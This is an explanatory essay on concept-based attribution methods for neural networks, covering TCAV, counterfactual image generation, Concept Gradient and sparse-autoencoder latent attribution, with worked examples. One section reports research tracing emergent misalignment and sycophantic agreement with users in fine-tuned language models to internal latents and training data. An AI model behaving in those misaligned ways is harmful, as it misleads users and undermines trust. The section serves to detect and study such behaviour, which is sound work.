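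The 0.76 is therefore weaker evidence of confounding than it first appears. It could come from a direction that leans towards orientation, from a tiny real response to colour, or from both. The results do show that TCAV is a poor measure of how much a concept matters. For the three strongly biased networks it gave 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00, while the true effects were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.58. Kim and colleagues mention using the sizes of the derivatives instead of their signs. That would help with the scale, but a derivative would still describe the effect of a very small change, and turning a bar from green to red is a large change.

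### Generating the missing picture

Photographs are harder to redraw than coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to redraw them. This network is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the code, a class label and a concept label.

To estimate an effect, they pick a code at random and decode it twice with the same class label, once with the concept switched on and once with it off. They then run the classifier on both pictures and average the difference in its outputs over many codes. A second version encodes a real photograph, decodes it with the concept switched, and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the new picture. This version can also explain individual photographs. Neither version needs the classifier's weights or gradients, whereas TCAV needs both.

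They tested the method on photographs of bathrooms and showers, two scenes that networks easily confuse, after pasting the same cut-out object into some of them. Because they could paste the object in or leave it out, they knew its true effect. They also trained networks to tell women from men in photographs of celebrities, using sets in which blonde hair was more common among the women.

| Concept | Share in first / second class | Reference effect | Random codes | Switched photographs | Correlational score |
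|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Random codes came close to the reference in every row. Switched photographs did well for hair but gave only half the effect of the pasted object in the 99/1 case. They also gave about half the effect on the bars, 0.30 against a true effect of 0.58.

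The results for hair are less convincing than those for the object. The true effect was unknown, so the reference came from StarGAN, another image generator, which is known for realistic changes of hair colour. If both generators changed the make-up along with the hair, their results would match but both be wrong.

The method mainly assumes that one concept can be changed while the others stay fixed, and that the generator has learned to separate that concept from whatever usually appears with it. The first assumption fails if the concepts exclude each other. The second is harder to meet, because the generator learns from the same kind of biased data as the classifier and may also draw cars whenever someone asks for a bicycle.

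Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks that can reveal when the generator has failed, though no statistical test can confirm that it has succeeded. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and on a set of coloured handwritten digits the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. Changing a meaningless random label should have almost no effect, and on the same digits the effect was 0.003.

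Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, objected that the approach needs either data the analyst can control closely or a very accurate generator, and that neither may be available. (They also doubt that a straight direction can represent every concept, which is a problem for TCAV.) The objection about generators is now much weaker. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a generator that lets users switch named concepts on and off while preserving the rest of the picture. Cohen (2025), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, generates pictures that change one classifier's output and checks whether a second classifier's output also changes, which would suggest that the two rely on related features.

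Even with better pictures, we still have to decide what should stay fixed. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a face older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, because they come with age. The definition that Goyal and colleagues use would keep the hair and glasses as they were. That is the right choice for finding out whether a classifier responds to wrinkles, but to find out how it would treat the same person at 70, the hair and glasses should be allowed to change. Both approaches measure causal effects, and those effects may differ greatly in size.

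### Which of two correlated features a model learns

In text classifiers, too, a concept can be associated with the model's predictions but have little effect on them. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, looked for concepts inside a small model that judged film reviews. Principal component analysis, a standard method, found a set of concepts that reproduced 85 per cent of the model's predictions, but removing one concept changed that figure by only 0.01 percentage points on average. Their own method found concepts whose removal changed the figure by 11 points, though they had trained it to find concepts with large effects.

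The bars don't show why a network sometimes uses an irrelevant feature and sometimes doesn't. In 2026, researchers studied this with the language model Qwen3-1.7B and 37 features of text, such as language, tone and whether the text contained a lie. They trained the model to sort passages into two classes that differed in two features, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then tested it on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it had learned. In this case, it sorted the passages by language.

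They did this for 663 pairs of features and found that a single number for each feature, its strength, predicted most of the results. When they left a pair out and predicted its winner from the remaining pairs, they were right 92 per cent of the time. Features that run through the whole text, such as language, were among the strongest, while lying and flattering agreement with the user were among the weakest. For example, a model trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths classed an unemotional passage of absurd falsehoods with the truths. AI agents ran most of the experiments. The lead researcher thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong, but is about 80 per cent confident in the overall story.

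The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the model's activations, much as TCAV does to learn its directions. The classifiers followed whichever feature changed the average activations more, and the researchers correctly predicted which feature that would be for 96.5 per cent of pairs. A concept activation vector for lying, learned from lies that were also emotional, would therefore probably point mostly towards emotion. Describing the intended feature in the prompt often corrected the fully trained model but hardly affected the linear classifiers.

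Adding counterexamples to the training data helped both, and the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. This fits the bars result, where a tenth of each class contradicted the colour rule and the network learned to ignore colour once it had enough data. Adding a whole third combination, such as English code, gave the right answer on the fourth in 69 per cent of cases. Most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

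## Taking a gradient with respect to a function of the input

A concept activation vector represents a concept by one direction that is the same for every picture. Many concepts have no such direction. For example, darkening a particular pixel may make one cell's outline rounder and another's less round, so the changes that increase circularity differ from picture to picture. In *Concept Gradient*, Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) allow a concept to be any smooth function $g(x)$ of the input. They then try to compute the derivative of the output $f$ with respect to $g$, which backpropagation doesn't supply.

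With a single input, the chain rule gives the answer:

$$\frac{df}{dg} = \frac{df}{dx} \cdot \frac{dx}{dg} = \frac{f'(x)}{g'(x)}$$

Suppose a model receives the side $x$ of a square and outputs $f = 6x$, and the concept is the area, $g = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the derivatives of $f$ and $g$ with respect to $x$ are both 6, so their ratio, which is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $g$, is 1. Raising the side to 3.01 raises the area from 9 to about 9.06 and the output from 18 to 18.06. The calculation works wherever $g'(x)$ is not zero, because the area then determines the side.

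With many inputs, one concept no longer determines the input. For this case, Bai and colleagues propose the formula

$$\mathrm{CG}(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|^2}$$

The numerator is the inner product of the two gradients, and the denominator is the squared length of the concept's gradient. A small step $s$ in the inputs changes $g$ by $\nabla g \cdot s$. Many steps raise $g$ at a rate of one unit, and the shortest is $\nabla g / \|\nabla g\|^2$. The inner product of this step with $\nabla f$ gives the formula, so Concept Gradient is the rate at which the output changes with the concept when the input changes as little as possible to raise the concept.

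### Many ways to raise a sum

Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $g = x_1 + x_2$. The gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so the formula gives $(3 + 1)/2 = 2$. But other changes also raise $g$ by 1:

| Change in the inputs | Change in $g$ | Change in $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ rises by 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_2$ rises by 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rise by 0.5 (the smallest change) | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1$ falls by 1, $x_2$ rises by 2 | 1 | −1 |

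If $x_1$ rises by $t$ and $x_2$ by $1 - t$, then $f$ changes by $1 + 2t$, which can be any number. Both functions are linear, so taking smaller steps doesn't help. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $g$ is undefined until someone specifies how the inputs change when $g$ does, as with the redness of the two-pixel picture in the first section.

Bai and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. Let $h(c)$ be any smooth rule that turns a concept value into an input with that value, so that $g(h(c)) = c$. Its derivative always has the form

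$$h'(c) = \frac{\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2} + r, \qquad r \cdot \nabla g = 0$$

Here $r$ is any change of input that leaves the concept unchanged. The derivative of the output depends on the choice of $r$, unless $\nabla f$ is perpendicular to every such $r$. Concept Gradient sets $r$ to zero.

The published version of *Concept Gradients* (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023) defends this choice with an example. The input is a colour $x_1$ and a shape $x_2$, the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, and the concept is colour. A rule that changes the shape by $\alpha$ for every unit of colour gives a score of $1 - \alpha$, and the paper treats every nonzero $\alpha$ as wrong. This is persuasive because colour and shape are separate inputs, and the smallest change that alters the colour leaves the shape fixed. In the sum example, the smallest change keeps the difference $x_1 - x_2$ fixed, which gives a score of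 2 because $f = 2(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)$. A user with no reason to keep that difference fixed has no reason to prefer 2 to 1 or 3.

The smallest change is sometimes a natural one. For a picture's average redness, it is an equal shift in every pixel, which gives the two-pixel picture a score of 4. In *A Unified Theory of Scale*, Huang (2026) proves a similar result for averages over zones of a map. In a linear model, changing a zone's average has a definite effect if every part of the zone shifts equally. If the parts may change in any way, the effect is definite only when all parts have the same effect.

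Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* illustrates this problem with a hypothetical medical example, in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. A patient with one high and the other low has a medium total. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect. A randomised trial of one drug would still produce a single number, but it would not show that another drug could give a very different one.

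*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to totals such as years of education, which add up kinds of schooling that affect wages differently. In the paper's linear model, the effect of the total is $\sum_j \beta_j d_j$, where $\beta_j$ is the effect of component $j$ and $d_j$ is how much that component changes when the total rises by 1. Setting $\beta = (3, 1)$ gives the table above. The paper argues that every causal claim about such a total assumes a choice of the $d_j$, even if the choice is unstated.

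The answer doesn't depend on this choice when the output depends on the input only through the concept. If $f = 2x_1 + 2x_2$, every way of raising $g$ by 1 raises $f$ by 2. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give a test for several concepts. Near an example, the output depends only on the concepts if the output's gradient is a weighted sum of the concepts' gradients. They measure departures from this condition on a scale from 0 to 1.

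For Steerling-8B, a language model built around named concepts, about 500 of its roughly 33,000 supervised concepts brought the departure below 0.1. This was measured on the internal state from which the model computes its next token. For Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, treating its written reasoning as the concepts gave departures above 0.8. A low departure is only partly reassuring, because the sum example has a departure of 0.2 and simple changes to its inputs still gave answers of 1, 2 and 3.

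### The smallest change depends on units

Suppose someone records the second input as $u = 10x_2$, as one might record a length in millimetres instead of centimetres. The same two functions are now $f = 3x_1 + 0.1u$ and $g = x_1 + 0.1u$, and the formula gives

$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{1^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{3.01}{1.01} \approx 2.98$$

The score has changed from 2 to 2.98, although the model, the example and the concept are the same. A given change in $x_2$ now counts as ten times as long, so the shortest step is almost entirely in $x_1$. With $u = kx_2$ the score is $(3k^2 + 1)/(k^2 + 1)$, and a suitable $k$ gives any value between 1 and 3. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* describes the general principle that the steepest direction depends on the measure of length, which makes steps in some directions count as longer than steps in others.

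This matters little for the pixels of a photograph, which share a scale. On a credit form, with income in dollars and age in years, which change is smallest depends on the arbitrary choice of units. Dividing each input by its standard deviation would remove this dependence, but the score would then depend on the dataset.

The problem is worse inside a network, where Bai and colleagues usually apply the method. As Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, any invertible linear transformation can stretch or mix a network's activations without changing the function the network computes, if later layers undo it. The network's behaviour therefore does not determine which coordinates to use for the activations, or how to measure which change to them is smallest.

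Bai and colleagues give the example of a model $f = 0.1x_0 + x_1$ whose hidden layer stores $x_0$ divided by 100. At that layer, the derivative along a concept activation vector is 10 for the concept $x_0$ and 1 for $x_1$, which reverses their true order. Their formula, Concept Gradient, gives the correct derivatives, 0.1 and 1, at every layer, but only because each concept depends on a single coordinate. For the concept $x_0 + x_1$, its result changes with the layer, from 0.55 at the input to 0.10 at the hidden layer.

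Picozzi proposes measuring a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities, which gives the same length in any coordinates. This suits Picozzi's aim of changing one behaviour of a language model while disturbing the others as little as possible. It is less suitable for measuring a concept's effect, because the shortest step that raises the concept by a given amount would then be the one that changes the output least. In the sum example, lowering $x_1$ by 0.5 and raising $x_2$ by 1.5 raises $g$ by 1 and leaves $f$ unchanged. If $f$ were the only output, the score would be zero. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on how the network represents the input, and leave an invariant method to future work.

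### Which other concepts stay fixed

The score of a concept also depends on which other concepts the analyst includes. Bai and colleagues consider $y = x_0 + x_1$ with the concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Applying the formula to each concept separately gives 1 for $c_0$ and $1.1/1.01 \approx 1.09$ for $c_1$. (The paper prints 1.01 for the second, which appears to be a slip.) But the two concepts together determine both inputs, so we can also write the output as a function of the concepts:

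$$y = -9c_0 + 10c_1$$

The joint scores are therefore −9 and 10. To raise $c_0$ by 1 while $c_1$ stays fixed, $x_0$ must rise by 1 and $x_1$ must fall by 10, so $y$ falls by 9. The smallest input change that raises $c_0$ by 1 leaves $x_1$ fixed and also raises $c_1$, so $y$ rises by 1. Both scores are correct, but they measure the effects of different input changes, and a user who saw only the first would think that $c_0$ strongly lowered the output.

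Bai and colleagues prefer separate scores because these match human judgements better. Separate scores are reasonable for listing relevant concepts, but finding out whether a model responds to beards apart from its response to men requires the joint score, or at least one that keeps the other concept fixed.

Spirtes and Scheines suggest that an analyst facing an ambiguous effect can report the whole range of answers, put probabilities on the different ways of making the change, or reply "can't tell". In the sum example, if neither input may fall, $f$ rises by between 1 and 3 for each unit increase in $g$. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* instead requires the modeller to state how the change comes about, for example by allowing only diets with comparable effects on the two kinds of cholesterol. For a concept in a picture, this would mean specifying an edit,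 such as changing every pixel's value by the same amount.

### Sine waves, birds and heart attacks

Bai and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with known derivatives. They defined two concepts, each a sine wave of a different input, and a target equal to 0.3633 times the first concept plus 0.2271 times the second. They trained one network to predict the target and two more to predict the concepts. The scores had a mean squared error of 0.0036 for Concept Gradient and 0.0347 for the best concept activation vector, or typical errors of about 0.06 and 0.19.

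This test avoided the main difficulty, because each concept depended on its own input and the true derivatives were unique. Scale may also explain part of the difference, since a concept activation vector gives the change in output per unit of activation, not per unit of the concept.

The larger test used about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for 112 attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. Bai and colleagues trained networks to name the species, then retrained copies to predict the attributes. They ranked the attributes by score and counted how many of the top 30 were among those that people had marked as relevant. The 2023 paper gives these shares:

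| Network | Photographs: concept vector | Photographs: Concept Gradient | Species: TCAV | Species: Concept Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.619 | 0.790 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.557 | 0.627 | 0.592 | 0.827 |
| VGG16 | 0.525 | 0.637 | 0.628 | 0.872 |

Concept Gradient did better throughout, although by less than in the 2022 version, which reported 0.98 against 0.73 for Inception v3. However, the labels describe the birds, not what the networks used to recognise them, so a correct explanation of a network that relied on the background would score badly on this test.

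The results also do not support dividing by the squared length. Without that division, the share for Inception v3 was 0.601 per photograph instead of 0.612, and the share per species did not change. The advantage over concept vectors probably came from the more flexible concept models, which predicted the attributes with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for the linear ones. Scoring all the attributes jointly lowered the share per photograph from 0.612 to 0.345.

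Choosing a layer involves a compromise. Early layers contain more information about the concept, but the concept model may use some that the original network ignores. Later layers contain mostly information that the original network uses, and may have lost some of the concept. The 2022 paper recommends retraining layers from the last one backwards until the concept model stops improving, and computing the scores at that layer. In the 2023 experiments, the second-to-last layer gave the best scores.

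The scores also depend on the design of the concept model. When Bai and colleagues explained an Inception v3 network at the pixel level, the share of relevant attributes was 0.87 with an Inception v3 concept model, 0.54 with a ResNet-50 and 0.49 with a VGG16. Srinivas's objection applies here too, since training doesn't determine much of the concept model's gradient. Starting the concept model from the weights of the network under study helps align the two gradients, but it may also make a concept look important merely because the two models share weights.

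A concept model can also learn a confounded concept. In the two-unit example with the coloured bars, a linear concept model fitted to the 60/40 pictures gives colour a score of about 0.41, although the true effect is zero. A more flexible concept model doesn't solve this, because the error comes from the examples.

Bai and colleagues also studied records of 1,700 heart attack patients, training one network to predict death and others to predict complications. Concept Gradient gave another heart attack a score of 3.47, chronic heart failure 3.27 and later angina −1.40, roughly in line with the medical literature. The concept vector gave chronic heart failure −1.26, which is hard to believe. But Concept Gradient gave rupture of the heart muscle, which is usually fatal, only 1.62, less than the 2.29 for atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of death by 1.5 times in men and 1.9 times in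 women. Agreement with the medical literature is also weak evidence that the scores are right, since a model may have learned something that differs from it, as the mortality model did about waists.

The method is most useful when the user can write the concept as a formula, such as the perimeter or circularity of a cell in a medical image. The user then doesn't need to train a concept model on examples that could be confounded. The score correctly measures how the output responds to one particular small edit, but the user still has to decide whether that edit is the one they care about.

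### Concepts with no small step

Some concepts, such as the number of words in a text, cannot change by a small amount. Moving the token vectors slightly doesn't change the word count, so its gradient is zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

The language of a passage is similar. One could translate an English passage into Spanish one word at a time, but each replacement is itself a jump from one vector to another. The presence of a claim has the same problem, because a CV either states that the applicant has a doctorate or doesn't.

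A common way round this is to train a classifier that outputs the probability that a passage is Spanish, or that it contains the claim. This probability is a smooth function of the vectors, so it has a gradient. But the derivative is then with respect to the classifier's confidence, and it depends heavily on how confident the classifier already is. If $p$ is the probability and $s$ the raw score behind it, the slope of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$, and so

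$$\mathrm{CG}_p = \frac{\mathrm{CG}_s}{p(1-p)}$$

At $p = 0.5$ this multiplies the score by 4, and at $p = 0.999$ by about 1,000. The most clearly Spanish passages would get the largest scores, even if the model under study responded to all of them the same way. Using the raw score avoids this, but its units are arbitrary. Either way, the small step leads to vectors that correspond to no text.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* offers measures that don't require learning the concept first. Bai and colleagues say that their own method needs a differentiable model with visible internals, and that predicting the effect of larger changes requires interventions. Intervening on a claim in a CV means comparing the model's output with and without the claim, which is the comparison behind the causal concept effect. The user must still decide what stays fixed, because adding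 a sentence about a doctorate also makes the CV longer.

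## Misaligned language models: gradients on features found inside the network

The derivative with respect to a concept is well defined if the network has an internal variable for that concept. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used such variables to look for the causes of bad behaviour in language models at OpenAI. After extra training on inaccurate health information, one of their models began to misbehave on other subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

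Dupre la Tour and Mossing took their variables from a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained to rebuild the activations at one layer by adding up a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a latent, and people can often tell what it stands for from the texts that activate it. The autoencoders they use typically have about 2 million latents, and they wanted to find the ones that caused the misaligned answers.

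### One backward pass for two million latents

Let $a_t$ be the list of activations at a middle layer for token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over a large set of prompts, and $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$. The loss $L$ is minus the log probability that the model gives to a particular answer. One can measure a latent's effect by setting the activation along $d_i$ to its average and recording how much the loss rises:

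$$\text{effect of latent } i = L(\text{latent } i \text{ set to its average}) - L(\text{latent } i \text{ unchanged})$$

This is an intervention, and it needs a separate run of the model for every latent, or about 2 million runs for a single token. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate the effect from the gradient $g_t$ of the loss with respect to the activations:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

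One forward pass gives $a_t$ and one backward pass gives $g_t$, for every token at once. Each latent then requires only two inner products. The score is the gradient times the difference from the average, as in the mortality model, with a minus sign because a lower loss means a more probable answer.

Suppose a latent is 3 units above its average and raising it by one unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Its score is $-(-0.2) \times 3 = 0.6$. Returning the latent to its average should lower the log probability of the answer by 0.6, which cuts the probability to about 55 per cent of its original value. A latent at its average value scores zero, even if its gradient is steep. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that the gradient alone finds latents that could best cause an answer, while attribution finds those that did cause it.

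The formula uses the activation along a latent's direction and ignores the part of the autoencoder that decides whether the latent is switched on. The 2 million latent directions must overlap because they lie in a space with far fewer dimensions, so a latent may score highly only because its direction is close to one the model uses. Suppose the model uses only the first latent's direction, (1, 0), and a second latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6). With $g = (-1, 0)$ and $a - \bar a = (1, 0)$, the first latent scores 1 and the second scores $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, even if the autoencoder has the second latent switched off.

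Many latents also raise the probability of any fluent answer. To remove these, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled both a misaligned answer $C$ and an aligned answer $C'$ from the same model with the same prompt, and subtracted one score from the other. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both answers and only the gradients differ:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\bigl((g_t^{C} - g_t^{C'}) \cdot d_i\bigr)\,\bigl((a_t - \bar a) \cdot d_i\bigr)$$

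A latent that helps both answers equally scores zero.

### Attribution against differences in activation

For the model trained on bad health data, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers and kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference in attribution. They labelled each latent with the words whose vectors lay closest to it, and the labels near the top of the list included "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". A second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

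They then tested each latent by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations, or suppressing it, while the model writes. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model and added it to a separate, aligned model. They also steered with random latents to estimate how much change to expect by chance. GPT-5 graded the answers. In both case studies, steering with many of the 100 latents increased or reduced the bad behaviour.

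OpenAI's earlier method picked latents by how much their activation differed between the misaligned model and the aligned one. This measures association, like comparing a network's outputs for red and green bars. For example, training on health misinformation might make medical latents more active without those latents causing the bad answers. Among the 100 latents with the largest activation differences, fewer could steer the models than among those picked by attribution, and their average effect was smaller.

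This is evidence for the gradient, but the two rankings also used different comparisons. The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two answers from one model, so some of the advantage may come from the better-matched comparison. A cleaner test would rank latents by how much their activation differs between the two sets of answers. This difference would need to be measured on the answers' own tokens, because it is always zero on the prompt.

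Steering is a good check because it changes the model's activations directly and doesn't rely on the linear estimate. Adding a latent to an aligned model shows whether the latent can cause misalignment, which is closer to what the plain gradient measures. Suppressing the latent in the misaligned model is a better test of whether it caused that model's misalignment.

The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. It was also the strongest tested latent for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. (These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model in the first study showed no misaligned behaviour before steering.) Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" latent, because the texts that activated it most were emotional political arguments and steering with it produced violent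 and extreme rhetoric. A grader would presumably count violent rhetoric as misaligned, so the latent's effect on misalignment is not very surprising, but it is stranger that it also makes a model agree too readily with its user.

### Averaging over prompts

A latent is the same direction at every token of every prompt, unlike a pixel or a word position, whose content changes between examples. Dupre la Tour and Mossing can therefore average a latent's score over all the tokens of a prompt and then over all the pairs, which reduces noise from particular wordings. This partly answers the objection that gradients explain only single examples.

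It is only a partial answer because positive and negative scores can still cancel. A latent that promotes misaligned answers to half of the prompts and prevents them for the other half would average about zero and drop out of the ranking. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about attribution between the layers of a network, deals with this by taking the root mean square of the scores. Like an average of absolute values, the result doesn't show the direction of the effect.

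One reader of that post argued that single examples deserve more attention, since averages lose what is peculiar to each case. Apollo Research replied that a single example gives a trivial answer inside a network, because the direction that mattered is always the one in which the activations pointed, and every example would become its own feature. Only a set of examples can show which directions the network uses repeatedly. This reply applies less to latents, because the autoencoder has already learned its directions from a large dataset, so an analyst can still score them on one prompt.

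*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with relying on single examples when tracing misalignment back to training data. Influence functions use gradients with respect to the weights to estimate how much each training example contributed to one chosen answer, and they tend to pick examples that share its wording. Kowal and colleagues instead estimate how much each example contributed to the activation of a direction that represents a trait, such as "evil". They removed the highest-scoring examples from four datasets that cause emergent misalignment and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. This changed the model's "evil" score more than removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence functions did.

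A much simpler method, which measures how strongly each training example activates the direction and uses no gradients, did about as well as influence functions in many settings. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds. So an association can be a good enough guide when the direction is well chosen and researchers can check the result by retraining.

### Where the linear estimate fails

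The formula for $\delta_{i,t}$ assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the current activation and the average, so it fails under saturation, as gradient times input did for $\min(x, 1)$. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge this and use the simple formula anyway.

Researchers have measured the error most carefully for attribution patching, which is the same estimate with a different baseline. Activation patching, the exact version, copies one component's activation from the model's run on a second prompt into its run on the first and records the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations.

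*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and true effects on 100 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair was like "Then, Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna", and the other swapped the names. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, which process each token separately, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.006, so the estimates were worthless there.

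They replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which treats some parts of the calculation as constants. For example, normalisation divides a network's activations by their overall size, and the method holds that size constant. With a single activation $x$, the output is $x/|x|$, which is 1 at $x = 5$ and has a gradient of zero. Holding the denominator at 5 gives a coefficient of 1/5 instead. If $x$ is 5 on the first prompt and −5 on the second, the output changes by −2. The gradient predicts a change of 0, while the new coefficient predicts $-10 \times 1/5 = -2$.

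On the same GPT-2 Large test, this raised the correlation from 0.006 to 0.956. It also did better than attribution patching across the eight models tested, and both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass. But the coefficients are no longer derivatives, and they can be wrong where the gradient is right. For example, if the second prompt has $x = 10$, the output doesn't change, but the coefficient predicts a rise of 1. The coefficients also depend on how a network computes its function, whereas the gradient depends only on the function itself.

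Integrated gradients are another remedy, with the path running between two internal activations instead of two inputs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) average the gradient at ten points on this path. They found that plain attribution patching was accurate for most latents in two small language models but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, where integrated gradients improved the estimates a lot. The extra computation grows with the number of points. It also grows with the depth of the network, because latents that feed into each other need separate calculations.

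Apollo Research recommends integrated gradients for measuring how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. With 1,000 features per layer, changing them pair by pair takes a million forward passes, while integrated gradients with ten steps take about 10,000 forward and backward passes. For a single interaction, changing the feature directly and measuring the effect takes less compute than integrated gradients.

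Choosing a baseline is still a problem inside the network. Suppose a unit squares its input, which is −1 or 1 equally often. The average input is 0, which gives an output of 0, but the average output is 1. If every layer uses its own average as the baseline, the scores at one layer no longer add up to the next layer's difference from its average. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline. One reader questioned why anyone should care about the gradient near a baseline, or want scores that sum to the output.

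### Circuits of latents

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find circuits, which are small sets of latents that together produce a behaviour. They trained or borrowed autoencoders for the layers of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and treated each latent as a variable in the model's computation. They added an "error" variable for the part of the activations that each autoencoder did not reconstruct, so that the latents and errors together still reproduced the model exactly.

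Their test was agreement between subject and verb, as in "The girls that the teacher sees *have*". They kept only the latents with large estimated effects and set everything else to its average. About 100 latents and error variables preserved most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 preserved most of Gemma's. With individual neurons in place of latents, it took about 1,500 and 50,000 to preserve half. (The comparison flatters the latents, because each error variable can carry a great deal of information.)

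The smaller circuits were also interpretable. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start and end of the clause about the teacher, and others promote the matching verb. The circuit interpreted for Pythia had 86 latents and error variables, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

Marks and colleagues then used latents to remove a shortcut. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels could not separate profession from gender. Attribution identified 67 latents that the Pythia classifier relied on. A person looked at what each one responded to and judged 55 irrelevant to profession. For Gemma, the figures were 46 and 43. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of biographies, where 50 per cent for gender means that the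 output is unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant latents switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Switched off, then retrained on the same biographies | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

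Switching off the same number of random latents made almost no difference. The gradient showed which latents the classifiers used, but a person had to decide which of those the classifiers should use. Marks and colleagues note that different people may label latents differently.

### When the network has no such variable

All of this depends on the network having a variable for the feature of interest. A feature can relate to a network's internals in three ways, and attribution gives a different kind of result for each.

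The network may compute the feature and use it, as the two language models do with whether the subject is singular or plural. Some latents respond to singular or plural nouns, and removing a few of the circuit's variables destroys the model's ability to choose the verb form. In this case, the derivative is well defined and attribution works as intended.

A feature may also be decodable from the activations even though later layers don't use it. In the two-unit network from the coloured bars example, one unit carried the colour and the later layers discarded it. A classifier trained on the activations (a probe) could decode the colour, and a sparse autoencoder might well learn a latent for it, since it is trained to reconstruct activations whether or not later layers use them. The gradient along the colour unit is zero, so attribution correctly assigns it zero, provided the analyst's direction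 for colour has no orientation component, unlike the direction in the TCAV example.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises using probes only to suggest hypotheses, which interventions should then test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes that probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares these results to a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Such results can occur without any training, so repeating an analysis on a random network is a useful control.

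Finally, the network may have no variable for the feature, even though its output varies with the feature. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add 9 and 5 to get 14, notice that the total has passed 12, and subtract 12. The network instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, which amounts to turning clock hands. On a clock face, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which leaves the hand at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

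The answer changes by 12 depending on whether the total passed 12, but no step of this method checks whether it did. After the turn, the hand is in the same place for 9 + 5 as for 1 + 1, so no probe could recover the feature from the hand's position. Before the turn, a probe could work it out from the two separate numbers, but only by doing the addition itself. Attribution can score the positions of the hands but not "passed 12", because that feature is a function of the input and the derivative of the answer with respect to it is undefined.

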